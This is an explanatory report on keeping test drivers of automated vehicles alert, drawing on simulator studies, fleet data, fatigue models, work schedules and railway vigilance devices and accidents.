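In a Munich driving simulator, Lu and colleagues tested a spoken request to monitor the road. They analysed data from 38 people who played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove itself. In one session, a voice said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before the car reached each zebra crossing. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed five seconds before the car reached the crossing. In another session, people got only the takeover request. In the last session, they got the monitoring request and pedestrians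 stepped out, but the car neither braked nor issued a takeover request.

| | Both requests | Takeover request only | Monitoring request only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from pedestrians appearing to braking | 1.86 s | 2.30 s | 2.37 s* |
| Average shortest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s | 1.98 s* |
| Drivers who hit the pedestrians | 0 | 1, who deliberately waited to see if the car would brake | 3 |

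*Leaves out the three drivers who never braked.

When a takeover request followed, the monitoring request got drivers to brake 0.44 seconds sooner. If a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, that is worth

8 × 0.44 ≈ 3.5 metres per second, or about 13 km/h

off its speed at any given moment. The prompts rarely made people overreact. They braked needlessly at only 1 of 114 crossings where nobody stepped out.

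The session without a takeover request is the most relevant to test drivers, because the car gave no sign that it had failed to detect the pedestrians. Drivers who had put down their game to watch the road took about as long to brake as drivers who had been playing until an alert sounded. The three drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. The researchers had told all the drivers that this request would come only if the car detected the danger, but in the earlier sessions it had come every time pedestrians appeared. People seem to have learned to respond to the request instead of the pedestrians.

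Test drivers should gain less from a monitoring request than these game players did, because test drivers are already supposed to be watching. A request might still help a driver whose mind has wandered. It needs only a map and the car's position, so a company could trigger it wherever its software has made mistakes before. These requests wouldn't help in places where the software has never failed, and drivers might start to assume the road ahead is safe whenever they don't get one.

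### Trivia and small talk

Trivia and small talk are supposed to counter passive fatigue by giving the driver more to do. Gershon and colleagues (2009) had ten people each complete two 140-minute drives in a simulator, steering manually. During one drive, an audio trivia game began after an hour. In *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, Atchley and colleagues (2014) describe a similar 90-minute experiment in which some drivers did a verbal task only towards the end.

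*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) reports a larger simulator experiment with 180 students. For the first 40 minutes, they drove by hand, steered while the car controlled its speed, or let the car do both. Some also answered trivia questions or talked on a hands-free phone for two ten-minute periods, the second ending at 40 minutes. Everyone then drove by hand, and two minutes later a van pulled out in front of them.

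In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Li and colleagues (2025) used a real automated car on a closed rural track in Australia instead of a simulator. Their 40 participants, whose average age was 57, watched videos for 35 minutes and then circled the track with nothing to do. On the sixth of seven laps, a voice agent called Zoe, which ran on an OpenAI language model, talked with 25 of them for two minutes, asking questions such as "Have you noticed any wildlife near the track?" The other 15 had no conversation.

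| Experiment | Effect on alertness | Effect on driving or response |
|---|---|---|
| Gershon and colleagues | More alert, mainly while the game was on | Better driving while the game was on |
| Atchley and colleagues | Brain measures showed more alertness | Better lane-keeping |
| 180 students | Less tired, but just as confused and keen to rest | Steadier lane-keeping, but no faster to brake for the van |
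| Cockram and colleagues | Average sleepiness fell from 4.5 to 3.4 out of 9 with Zoe, and rose from 4.1 to 4.7 without | Not reported |

The effects on alertness are fairly consistent but may be brief. Cockram's participants gave their last rating within minutes of talking to Zoe, so the study can't show whether they would still have felt better half an hour later. Some also kept yawning and blinking slowly. If a driver needs to keep talking to stay alert, talking will compete with watching the road for their attention throughout the shift.

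The effects on driving are harder to apply to test drivers. Lane-keeping improved in several experiments, but a test vehicle steers itself. The test driver has to notice errors and act on them, and the closest evidence on that is mixed. The 180 students braked no sooner for the van after trivia or a phone call, and 118 of them hit it. But in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, texting or talking during the automated part of the drive prevented slow braking afterwards. Cockram and colleagues also describe simulator research by Mahajan's team, in which drivers were less sleepy and 39% more likely to take over successfully when a recorded voice spoke to them every three minutes.

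Feeling more alert also doesn't reliably mean responding faster. The students felt less tired but braked no sooner. In another experiment in the same paper, people who played a quiz game braked sooner for a crashed car but felt just as sleepy. A company that judged a chatbot by how sleepy its drivers said they felt could therefore adopt one that doesn't make them any safer.

One participant touched the steering wheel when Zoe first spoke, apparently mistaking the voice for a takeover request. Another worried that questions about what was around the car would make people look away from the road. In a test vehicle, a chatbot would need to sound different from any alert, ask only about the road ahead, and stop talking as soon as the driver had to concentrate.

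### Should companies ban conversation?

The argument against a total ban is that silence makes a monotonous job more monotonous. Researchers at Virginia Tech found some support for this in about three million miles of video and vehicle data from 203 commercial drivers. FMCSA, the American truck safety regulator, summarised their study in a 2009 brief, *Driver Distraction in Commercial Vehicle Operations*. The researchers compared what drivers were doing during 4,452 safety-critical events and during 19,888 randomly chosen moments of normal driving.

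| Activity | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Talking or listening on a hands-free phone | 0.4 |
| Talking or listening on CB radio | 0.6 |
| Talking or listening on a hand-held phone | 1.0 |
| Dialling a phone | 5.9 |
| Texting | 23.2 |

An odds ratio below 1 means the activity was less common in the events than in normal driving. For example, if drivers were on hands-free calls in 10% of normal moments, an odds ratio of 0.4 would mean they were on them in about 4% of the events. The researchers suggested that talking may keep drivers alert, while dialling and texting take their eyes off the road. They recommended that fleets let drivers talk on a phone or CB radio.

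Later fleet studies also found that hands-free calls had a protective effect. Trucknews' *Can hands-free conversations protect drivers?* reports that Virginia Tech found this effect again in data from more than 13,000 trucks and buses. MHL News' *A Driver Distraction Study's Surprising Results* reports the same effect in a study of 172 truck drivers and 73 bus drivers, probably because the calls relieved boredom, but says the study found hand-held calls risky.

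This evidence has the advantage that it comes from professionals at work, but it doesn't prove that the calls prevented anything. Drivers choose when to talk, and a sensible driver calls on a quiet road and hangs up in heavy traffic. Calls would then seem protective even if they had no effect. Only 21 of the 4,452 events in the 2009 brief were crashes, while 1,215 were unintended drifts out of the lane. Talking may well stop a drowsy trucker from drifting, but that helps less when software is steering.

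The case for banning conversation is that people monitor less well when they also have to talk. The airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator missed far more altitude callouts when they were also talking or operating equipment. Laboratory studies have found that phone conversations make people drive worse, and that listening and replying to speech interferes with spotting hazards. A driver is also less likely to miss an urgent callout if nobody is chatting.

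A ban on phone calls seems justified for test drivers. The person at the other end can't see the road and doesn't know when to stop talking, and the AVSC code already bans personal phones. The case for banning all conversation between two people in the vehicle is weaker, because both can see a junction coming. A reasonable compromise would be to allow casual talk on quiet stretches and only call-outs everywhere else. But that is a judgement from indirect evidence, and casual talk could do more harm than boredom does.

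### Testing it on test drivers

None of these experiments measured how well test drivers supervise an automated vehicle with and without talking. The participants were learners, students and other volunteers, and the commercial drivers in the fleet studies drove ordinary trucks and buses. A trained safety driver rode with each of Cockram's participants, but only as a backup.

A company could fill this gap during normal testing by randomly assigning shifts to silence, scripted call-outs or occasional prompts. It could then compare how many harmless planned errors drivers noticed, and how quickly, in the first and last hours of each shift. Drivers would have to report each error by pressing a button, because those already talking might otherwise be more likely to mention it.

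## How long should a spell of monitoring last?

About half an hour is a sensible limit for one spell of monitoring. Most of the decline in laboratory observers' performance happens within that time, and even a short rest reverses much of it. But short spells don't help a driver who came to work without enough sleep, so a schedule needs other limits too.

In one version of his Clock Test, Mackworth had people alternate half-hour watches with half-hour rests. They detected about as many double jumps in later watches as in the first, while people who watched for two hours without a break got worse. The rests took up half the session, and a company would want to know whether five-minute rests would work as well. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* credits Mackworth with showing that breaks ease the decline, but treats the best way to structure them as an open question.

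### Rest or a different task?

Helton and Russell (2015) compared resting with switching tasks in *Rest is best*. Small ovals flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and students pressed a key when one appeared 25 mm from the centre instead of 20 mm. The task is demanding enough to cause performance to decline within five minutes.

In the larger of two experiments, 521 students watched the ovals for three and a half minutes. For the next 1.76 minutes, some rested, some did another task and some kept watching. Then they all watched the ovals again. The table compares the last period before those 1.76 minutes with the first period after them. A′ measures sensitivity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

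| During the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, with a countdown | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882* | 4 ms slower* |
| Watching for a particular letter | 0.867 | 0.871* | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853* | 18 ms slower |
| Carrying on with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

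*Change not statistically significant.

Only rest improved both measures. Among the other tasks, remembering letters helped the most, probably because it had the least in common with watching for ovals. In the smaller experiment, with 266 students, those who switched to watching for a letter lost almost as much sensitivity as those who continued the original task.

This matters when a company chooses what drivers do between spells of monitoring. Searching recorded drives for software errors takes a driver out of the vehicle, but it is still a visual search for rare events. Writing up a fault or planning a route is probably a better break.

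Ariga and Lleras found that a much shorter interruption helped. In *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, people kept digits in memory while watching a screen. Performance declined steeply among those who had to recall the digits only at the end, but not among those who had to recall them now and then. Ariga and Lleras proposed that people gradually lose hold of the goal of watching, and that briefly dropping the goal renews it.

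Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, challenged that conclusion. The disagreement is partly about why attention declines. A brief memory task should help if people have lost track of the goal, but not if some mental resource has run low. Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, also compared a demanding task with rest and reported that both helped. On balance, rest is the safer choice, but other work can help if it is different enough from monitoring.

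*Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* found that rest and exercise restored vigilance to a similar degree, so people don't have to sit still during a break. But they need to know when it will end. Helton and Russell suggest that some breaks fail because a person who might have to restart at any moment is still keeping watch. A test driver who moves to the passenger seat and keeps looking for errors isn't resting either.

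### How soon does the decline return?

Sensitivity can recover within two minutes, but response speed may take longer. Across all the groups in the larger experiment, average sensitivity (A′) fell from 0.900 to 0.865 before the interruption, and response times rose from 505 to 554 milliseconds. The students who rested during the interruption had an A′ of 0.913 afterward, slightly above the groups' starting average. Their response times improved by only 12 milliseconds, about a quarter of the average slowing.

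The experiment ended less than two minutes after the break, too soon to measure how long the benefit lasted. Helton and Russell cite a 2014 experiment by Ross, Russell and Helton as further evidence that breaks help, but an employer can't use a benefit seen straight after one break to decide when the next break is due.

If rest restarts the process, the decline should return about as fast as it first appeared, which for the ovals would be a few minutes. In the simple visual tasks that Teichner pooled, at least half the decline came in the first 15 minutes, so a half-hour watch would include much of it. Half an hour is therefore a compromise between losing attention and changing drivers constantly. Two minutes' rest may also help someone who has worked for six hours much less than a student who has just started.

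### Three clocks

A schedule has to keep track of three things, which build up at different rates and need different remedies.

| Clock | What tends to build up | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes since the last break | Lapses, caution and passive fatigue | Rest or different work |
| Hours into the shift | Tiredness from the day's work | Longer breaks and a limit on the shift |
| Time of day and earlier sleep | Sleepiness | Sleep, and fewer night shifts |

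Passive fatigue can start early. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) used earlier research to predict that people in a simulator study at Ford would show signs of it within 15 minutes when they supervised automation with nothing else to do.

How long a driver has been working also depends on which clock is used. When the Uber vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, its test driver had been driving for about 45 minutes but was nearly two and a half hours into her shift. According to the NTSB, she had got home from her previous shift at 3:15 that morning, then travelled to Tucson and back, 109 miles each way, before starting work at 7:30 p.m. Fatigue did not contribute to this crash, but a limit on driving hours would not count such a journey.

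### A simple model of sleepiness

Fatigue models use when someone slept and the time of day to estimate how sleepy they are. Many build on the two-process model, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, S, which rises while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. The other is the body clock, C, which makes people more alert at some times of day than at others.

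After h hours awake, starting from a pressure of S₀:

S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−h/18)

After h hours asleep:

S = S₀ × e^(−h/4)

The body clock at hour T of the day is roughly:

C = 0.2 × cos[2π(T − 17) / 24]

Subtracting C from S gives a sleepiness index. The 18 and 4 are typical time constants, in hours. The 0.2 and the alertness peak at 17:00 are illustrative, as is the assumption that everyone below wakes from their main sleep with a pressure of 0.2.

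| Driver, four hours into a shift | Sleep | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift from 09:00 | Woke at 07:00 | 0.33 |
| Night shift from 23:00 | Woke at 11:00 | 0.84 |
| Night shift from 23:00, with a nap | Woke at 11:00, slept again from 21:00 to 22:30 | 0.68 |

All three drivers have worked for the same time, but the night drivers are much sleepier. The nap helps, but a 20-minute coffee break wouldn't lower the index at all, because the driver would stay awake and the body clock would keep moving towards its low point.

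The model leaves out time spent monitoring. It counts hours at work only as hours awake, however tiring the work was, so a driver who has just watched a reliable vehicle for two hours gets the same index as a colleague who has spent those hours at a desk. The basic version also leaves out caffeine, poor sleep and differences between people, and the index isn't the probability that a driver will miss an error. A company could use the index to spot dangerous rosters, but not to decide how long each watch should be.

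### The driver who slept through the alerts

In June 2018 a Waymo test car ran into the median of a freeway in Mountain View, California, but nobody was hurt. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* relays an account by the news site The Information. People who said they had seen video of the incident thought the driver had dozed off after about an hour on the road. The driver's foot reportedly pressed the accelerator, which switched the automation off, and the driver didn't respond to the alerts.

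In its report to California regulators, as Jalopnik quotes it, Waymo said that the driver switched off the automation and "let the vehicle drift out of its lane", which supports part of this account. The quoted sentence doesn't mention sleep, so the claim that the driver fell asleep rests on unnamed witnesses. The incident also shows that records of disengagements can be misleading, because they can count a sleeping driver's press of a pedal as a decision to take over.

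If the witnesses were right, the driver was asleep, which is different from a vigilance decrement. A driver whose vigilance has declined may miss a slow drift but will usually hear an alarm. *Waymo's autonomous vehicle crashed after it's human backup driver fell asleep* (TaxiPoint, 2018) reports that this driver missed several alerts, including a bell that rings when the car changes to manual mode. Without the driver's sleep history, we can't tell how much monotony and lost sleep each contributed.

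TaxiPoint reports that Waymo then put two safety drivers in its cars for all night-time tests. A colleague can easily notice when a driver has fallen asleep, but can't as easily tell when a driver whose eyes are open has stopped paying attention. Both drivers may also be sleepy at four in the morning.

Jalopnik also reports that someone at a meeting raised concerns about contract drivers spending too long on the road, and was told that drivers could stop whenever they needed to. Airport screeners did well when they could choose their own breaks. But with compulsory breaks, drivers don't have to ask. A sleepy driver may not recognise the problem in time, and a contractor may worry about seeming unreliable.

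*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) later set out a broader approach to preventing, monitoring and reducing fatigue during road tests. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022), drivers regularly rate their own fatigue in surveys, and supervisors can respond with a break, physical activity or other work. Waymo's safety research lead, Francesca Favaro, told Axios that drivers should assess themselves before, during and after a shift, and take frequent breaks (*Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*, 2022). A survey before the shift is especially useful because it can identify a driver who is already short of sleep.

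### Limits in practice

Limits on continuous monitoring range from minutes to hours.

| Job | Longest spell | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Airport X-ray screening, European Union rules | Normally 20 minutes | At least 10 minutes away from the images |
| Air traffic control, traditional British rules | 2 hours | 30 minutes in total |
| Uber test drivers before the Tempe crash | 4.5 hours | 20 to 40 minutes |
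| Uber test drivers after the Tempe crash | 2 hours | Compulsory |

The screening limit fits the laboratory evidence best, because much of the decline appears within 20 minutes. But it may be stricter than the job needs, since screeners allowed to work for up to an hour caught as many fake threats as those held to the limit, except when they were very busy. The two-hour limit for controllers also has some experimental support, because participants in Thackray and Touchstone's simulated radar task slowed down in the last half-hour of a two-hour watch.

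Uber's limits seem to be based more on custom. After the crash, Uber modelled its fatigue policy on a programme for the trucking industry, according to the NTSB. It also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from 10 hours of driving to 4 hours a shift. European lorry drivers must also take a break after 4.5 hours, but they spend that time steering rather than monitoring.

The new limits were a clear improvement, but a two-hour watch is still four times as long as Mackworth's. Nobody can tell from Uber's later record how much the shorter spells helped, because the company also added a second person, monitored drivers with cameras and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

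Uber had no dedicated policy on fatigue before the crash. In a memo a month before it, the company had reminded supervisors that tired drivers should go home if necessary, without being disciplined. This rule was sensible but relied on someone noticing that the driver was tired.

### An eight-hour schedule

This schedule is for one driver on a day shift. It limits each spell of monitoring to half an hour and separates pairs of spells with manual driving, which the driver can start without finding a safe place to stop.

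| Time | Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00–09:30 | Desk: briefing on software changes | 30 |
| 09:30–10:00 | Monitoring | 30 |
| 10:00–10:20 | Manual driving | 20 |
| 10:20–10:50 | Monitoring | 30 |
| 10:50–11:10 | Break | 20 |
| 11:10–12:10 | Desk: fault reports | 60 |
| 12:10–12:40 | Monitoring | 30 |
| 12:40–13:00 | Manual driving | 20 |
| 13:00–13:30 | Monitoring | 30 |
| 13:30–14:15 | Lunch | 45 |
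| 14:15–15:15 | Desk: route planning | 60 |
| 15:15–15:45 | Monitoring | 30 |
| 15:45–16:05 | Manual driving | 20 |
| 16:05–16:35 | Monitoring | 30 |
| 16:35–17:00 | Desk: debriefing | 25 |

The driver spends four hours in the seat, three monitoring and one driving by hand, which is within Uber's later limit. The longest unbroken spell of monitoring is 30 minutes, but only if manual driving counts as a break. The driver still has to watch the road while driving by hand, and the longest stretch in the seat is 80 minutes. Manual driving should counter passive fatigue and refresh the driver's feel for the steering, but it may not restore vigilance as well as rest does. A cautious company could replace manual driving with rest whenever the vehicle can stop.

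Limiting monitoring to three hours per shift would considerably increase the number of shifts needed. It would take eight shifts to complete 24 hours of automated driving, compared with six if drivers monitored for the full four hours that Uber allowed.

The same schedule would be much riskier at night. If it began at 23:00, the longest watch would still be 30 minutes, but the last one would end at 06:35. For a driver who had woken at 11:00 and not napped, the sleepiness index would then be 0.91, compared with 0.33 at the end of the last watch on the day shift. More coffee breaks wouldn't fix that, so the company would have to finish the monitoring earlier in the night, give drivers time to sleep beforehand, or move the tests to the day.

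## What do train drivers' vigilance devices teach?

Railways have tried for generations to check that a driver is still watching for signals. Their devices can detect when a driver lets go of a control or fails to press a button, but a driver can hold the control and press the button without paying attention.

Train driving is the longest-standing precedent for test driving. Trained, paid drivers pass many signals that need little response, but must not miss a red one. If they do, the error is usually recorded, because the signalling system detects the train beyond the signal. British railways call this a signal passed at danger, or SPAD, and count it even if the train overruns by only a few metres. A company testing automated vehicles usually has no such record of the vehicle errors its drivers missed. However, SPADs don't measure attention alone, because slippery rails and misjudged braking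 can also cause them.

| Device | What it senses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dead man's pedal or handle | Pressure from a foot or hand | A limp leg, a resting arm or a wedge holds it down |
| Timed vigilance device | A press or release at intervals | The driver responds out of habit |
| Automatic Warning System | A button press after a warning horn | The driver silences the horn without taking in the signal |
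| Train protection | The train passing a red signal or going too fast | The driver resets it and drives on |

### A pedal that a limp leg could hold down

A dead man's pedal brakes the train if the driver stops pressing it. On 31 January 2003, a train from Sydney to Port Kembla sped up under full power after leaving Waterfall station in New South Wales. It overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit, killing the driver and six passengers. According to *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation, the driver had very probably collapsed at the controls because of an existing medical condition, but the pedal did not stop the train as it should have.

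Once a driver had pressed the pedal, a force of 39 to 54 newtons, about the weight of 4 to 5.5 kg, could keep it down. Investigators asked police volunteers of the driver's build to pretend to be unconscious in a simulator. The weight of their legs could hold the pedal down, and in one posture a single foot was enough.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose, by wedging the stick of a signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 carriages they sampled, although maintenance staff may have made some of them. Railway Gazette reports that a driving instructor warned in 1988 that a driver could wedge a foot between the pedal and a heater. Three later safety reports confirmed the weakness, but managers took no effective action.

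### Responding on time

A timed device can detect an unconscious driver even if a limp leg is still holding down the control, because the driver can't respond on cue. Peter and colleagues describe the German version, in which the driver holds down a control and has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights, a horn sounds at 32.5 seconds, and the train stops automatically at 35 seconds.

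The Waterfall train had no vigilance device. A study for the inquiry concluded that the type already fitted to some other trains in the state would have prevented the crash, because the train ran for more than a minute after the driver's last likely action. But the investigators warned that a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than even the shortest cycle.

A train also travels farther in a fixed interval at higher speed. In 35 seconds, it covers about 780 metres at 80 km/h and twice that at 160 km/h. Railway Gazette's *Space-Interval Driver's Vigilance Device* (1955) describes a Swiss alternative that measured distance instead of time. Neither version requires the driver to look at anything, and a driver who has responded thousands of times can respond without thinking.

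### Two warnings silenced at Purley

British railways introduced the Automatic Warning System (AWS) in the 1950s to draw drivers' attention to signals. A magnet between the rails, about 187 metres before each signal, triggers a sound in the cab. A bell means green, and the driver doesn't have to respond. A horn means red, yellow or double yellow, and the driver has to press a button within three seconds or the train brakes. A disc then turns yellow and black as a reminder.

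On 4 March 1989, a train approached Purley, south of London, at 60 to 70 mph. The driver passed a double yellow signal and then a single yellow, which meant he should prepare to stop at the next signal. That signal was red, but he braked only when he saw it, and his train hit the back of another train, killing five passengers.

The driver had 22 years' experience and had never passed a red signal without permission. He did not remember either yellow signal. Tests found no fault in the signals or the Automatic Warning System (AWS). In the Department of Transport's *Report on the Collision that occurred on 4th March 1989 at Purley* (1990), the inspector therefore concluded that the driver must have silenced the horn twice without heeding it.

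This could become automatic because the driver makes the same movement for all three warnings, has only three seconds to do it, and gets immediate relief from the noise. Often the next signal clears before the train reaches it, so nothing bad follows. With enough repetition, the driver can come to press in response to the horn alone, without reading the signal first.

Once that happens, a press says almost nothing about attention. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a driver's attention has lapsed at 10% of warnings. The driver silences 99.9% of horns when attentive and, out of habit, 95% when not. After a press, the chance that attention has lapsed is

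(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.999) ≈ 9.6%

which is barely lower than the 10% before it. A car that checks for a hand on the wheel has the same weakness, as the Swedish test-track crashes showed.

### Braking whatever the driver does

The inspector recommended automatic train protection, which controls the train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. It would have prevented the Purley collision. But fitting it across the network proved too expensive, according to BBC News. By the end of 2003, Britain had instead widely installed the simpler Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that passes a red signal fitted with the system or approaches one much too fast.

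After TPWS stops a train, the driver can still wrongly drive on. In August 2006, again at Purley, a freight train passed a red signal by 35 metres before TPWS stopped it. *Report 27/2007* (2007) describes how the driver immediately reset the equipment and drove on without speaking to the signaller. He had made a wrong assumption about his instructions or route. He had not collapsed or ignored an alarm, so a device for checking alertness would probably not have helped. He stopped at a later signal, which had been changed to red, and nobody was hurt.

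British train drivers passed about 700 signals at danger in 1970, fewer than 500 in 1979 and more than 800 in 1988, according to the Department of Transport. The rail union RMT's summary of official reports, *ORR, RAIB, RSSB Annual Health and Safety Reports 2024/25*, gives a total of 306 for 2024/25, up 6% on the year before.

The total is therefore more than 60% lower than in 1988, but not all of that fall is due to TPWS. Trains, training and signalling also changed over those 36 years, and the number of red signals that drivers met may have changed too. TPWS often acts only after a train has passed the signal, and that still counts as a SPAD. Its main benefit should be fewer collisions after a SPAD, which the total doesn't measure.

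SPADs can also increase without a similar increase in danger. They rose by more than 60% between 1979 and 1988, while serious accidents stayed at around 30 a year. More recently, ORR, the British rail regulator, reported another increase in SPADs but a fairly stable number of high-risk events.

### Forty-nine seconds with little to do

Trams are closer to cars than trains are, because tram drivers rely mostly on what they can see ahead instead of signals. Early on 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a sharp curve at Sandilands at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven passengers. The limit was 20 km/h, and any speed above 49 km/h would have overturned the tram.

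The driver of the tram that overturned on a curve at Sandilands junction in Croydon had taken that curve at least 693 times in less than two years. He had almost nothing to do for about 49 seconds before it, on a long, straight stretch through tunnels. *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, concludes that he had probably lost awareness of the driving task because his workload was so low, and may have fallen asleep briefly. He was only 74 minutes into his shift, but may have been short of sleep.

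The tram's dead man's handle worked when investigators tested it, so the driver must have kept pressing it. The weight of an arm can be enough to keep it pressed. After the crash, the tramway set the required force at 5.5 to 8.5 newtons, about the weight of 560 to 870 grams. Unlike the Waterfall driver, the tram driver recovered enough to brake before the curve, but he braked too late, possibly because he was confused about which way the tram was heading.

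### Supervising a train that drives itself

On some automated trains, software controls the speed while a driver in the cab watches the track and instruments, much like a test driver. In a two-hour simulator study of 26 train drivers, Brandenburger and Wittkowski found that the drivers grew more tired over time, but no more so with automation than when driving manually (*Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*).

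The study had so few drivers that it could have missed a modest difference. Train drivers also never steer, so automation takes less work away from them than from car drivers. The result is therefore weak evidence that supervising a car is no more tiring than driving it.

Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019), in *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, also studied people who supervise highly automated trains from a control centre. These operators had a higher workload, and the researchers suggest that this kind of automation could reduce the fatigue long associated with train driving. If so, people may do better when automation gives them a new job than when it leaves them in the cab with little to do. A test driver can't move to a control centre, but a company could alternate monitoring with manual driving, as Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich advise.

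They also describe eye-tracking research on drivers using a European system that shows signalling information on a screen in the cab. The drivers watched the screen almost continuously and only glanced at the track. That may be reasonable when the screen shows everything the driver must obey, but a test vehicle's screen doesn't show all of that.

### Pointing and calling

Japanese railway workers point at a signal or instrument and call out its state. In a 1994 test by a Japanese railway research institute, described by EMBS, an engineering society, workers made 2.38 errors per 100 actions on a simple task when they took no special precautions. When they pointed and called, they made 0.38 errors per 100 actions, a reduction of 84%. Pointing alone or calling alone reduced errors less.

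In *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (2013), Shigemori, Sato and colleagues used five experiments to test why pointing and calling works. The possible reasons they examined included that pointing brings the eyes to the target sooner and that the routine strengthens memory.

Calling out signals has an important advantage over the AWS button. A driver presses the same button to silence the horn for a yellow signal as for a red one, but has to say a different word for each, and so has to look. The habit could still become automatic if the signal is nearly always green, and a driver might say "green" before checking.

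The 1994 result also came from a simple task, and is little evidence of how well people notice something unexpected. On the road, calling out every hazard could delay the driver's response, as it did in the commentary experiments. Pointing and calling is better suited to fixed checks when there is time, such as confirming that the software is ready before switching it on. A spoken check might have caught the TuSimple truck's faulty start-up if the display showed the problem.

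### How far does the comparison hold?

Train drivers know where the signals are and what they mean, and usually get plenty of warning before a red one, whereas test drivers have to recognise hazards and software errors that can take almost any form.

| | Main-line train | Automated test vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Fixed by the track | Chosen by the software in open traffic |
| What the driver watches for | Signals in known places | Other road users, and errors with no agreed sign |
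| Example of the time available | At least 32 seconds between the two yellow signals at Purley | 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact in Tempe |
| Automatic backup | Can use the known positions of signals and speed limits | Has to detect most hazards for itself |

The Purley figure assumes that the train was travelling at 70 mph and that the signals were 1,100 yards apart, the shortest distance consistent with the report. A train takes much longer to stop than a car, so the driver needed some of that time to brake. But after a momentary lapse he still had other chances to respond, which a test driver may not get.

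Timed devices transfer worst to cars. A car at 40 mph travels more than 600 metres in the 35 seconds that the German device allows, and the Tempe emergency lasted only about a sixth of that time. ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, doubted that such devices would work as well even on busy city railways, partly because trains there run so close together. On the road, they could detect a driver who has collapsed or fallen asleep, but rarely in time to prevent a crash that is already developing.

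Automatic braking transfers better to test vehicles, as Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest, though it can't cover every hazard. The 2006 incident at Purley suggests that after a backup system intervenes in a test vehicle, someone other than the driver should have to agree before the test continues, because the driver may still hold the mistaken belief that caused the problem.

The Waterfall accident shows that a second person can't always be relied on to step in. The train had a guard who was supposed to stop it if the driver collapsed, but he didn't. According to Railway Gazette, speeding was common and the guard's training was inadequate. Investigators also found that some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers, and that drivers expected guards to call them before using the emergency brake. A second person in a test vehicle needs clear authority to stop it and practice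 doing so.

Near misses can reveal a dangerous place before anyone is hurt. In the five years before the 1989 collision at Purley, different drivers had passed the same signal at red four times. The driver in the collision went to prison for manslaughter, but a court overturned his conviction in 2007 because of new information. At Sandilands, 21 of the 59 tram drivers who answered a questionnaire said they had missed their usual braking point in the tunnels. Nine of them had used the emergency brake to slow down for the curve.

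None of the drivers had told their managers about these incidents, mainly because they feared the consequences. Test drivers may have the same reason to keep quiet about an error they noticed late.

Croydon's trams later got devices that monitor drivers' alertness, similar to the cameras in test cars. Leach (2025), in *Exploring the effectiveness of driver attention and alertness monitoring devices*, reports that fatigue events fell by 75% and distraction events by 30%, while drivers reported four times as many incidents as before. The tramway made other changes after the crash, so the devices may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the rise in reports illustrates that a company can hear about more incidents while its drivers are becoming safer.
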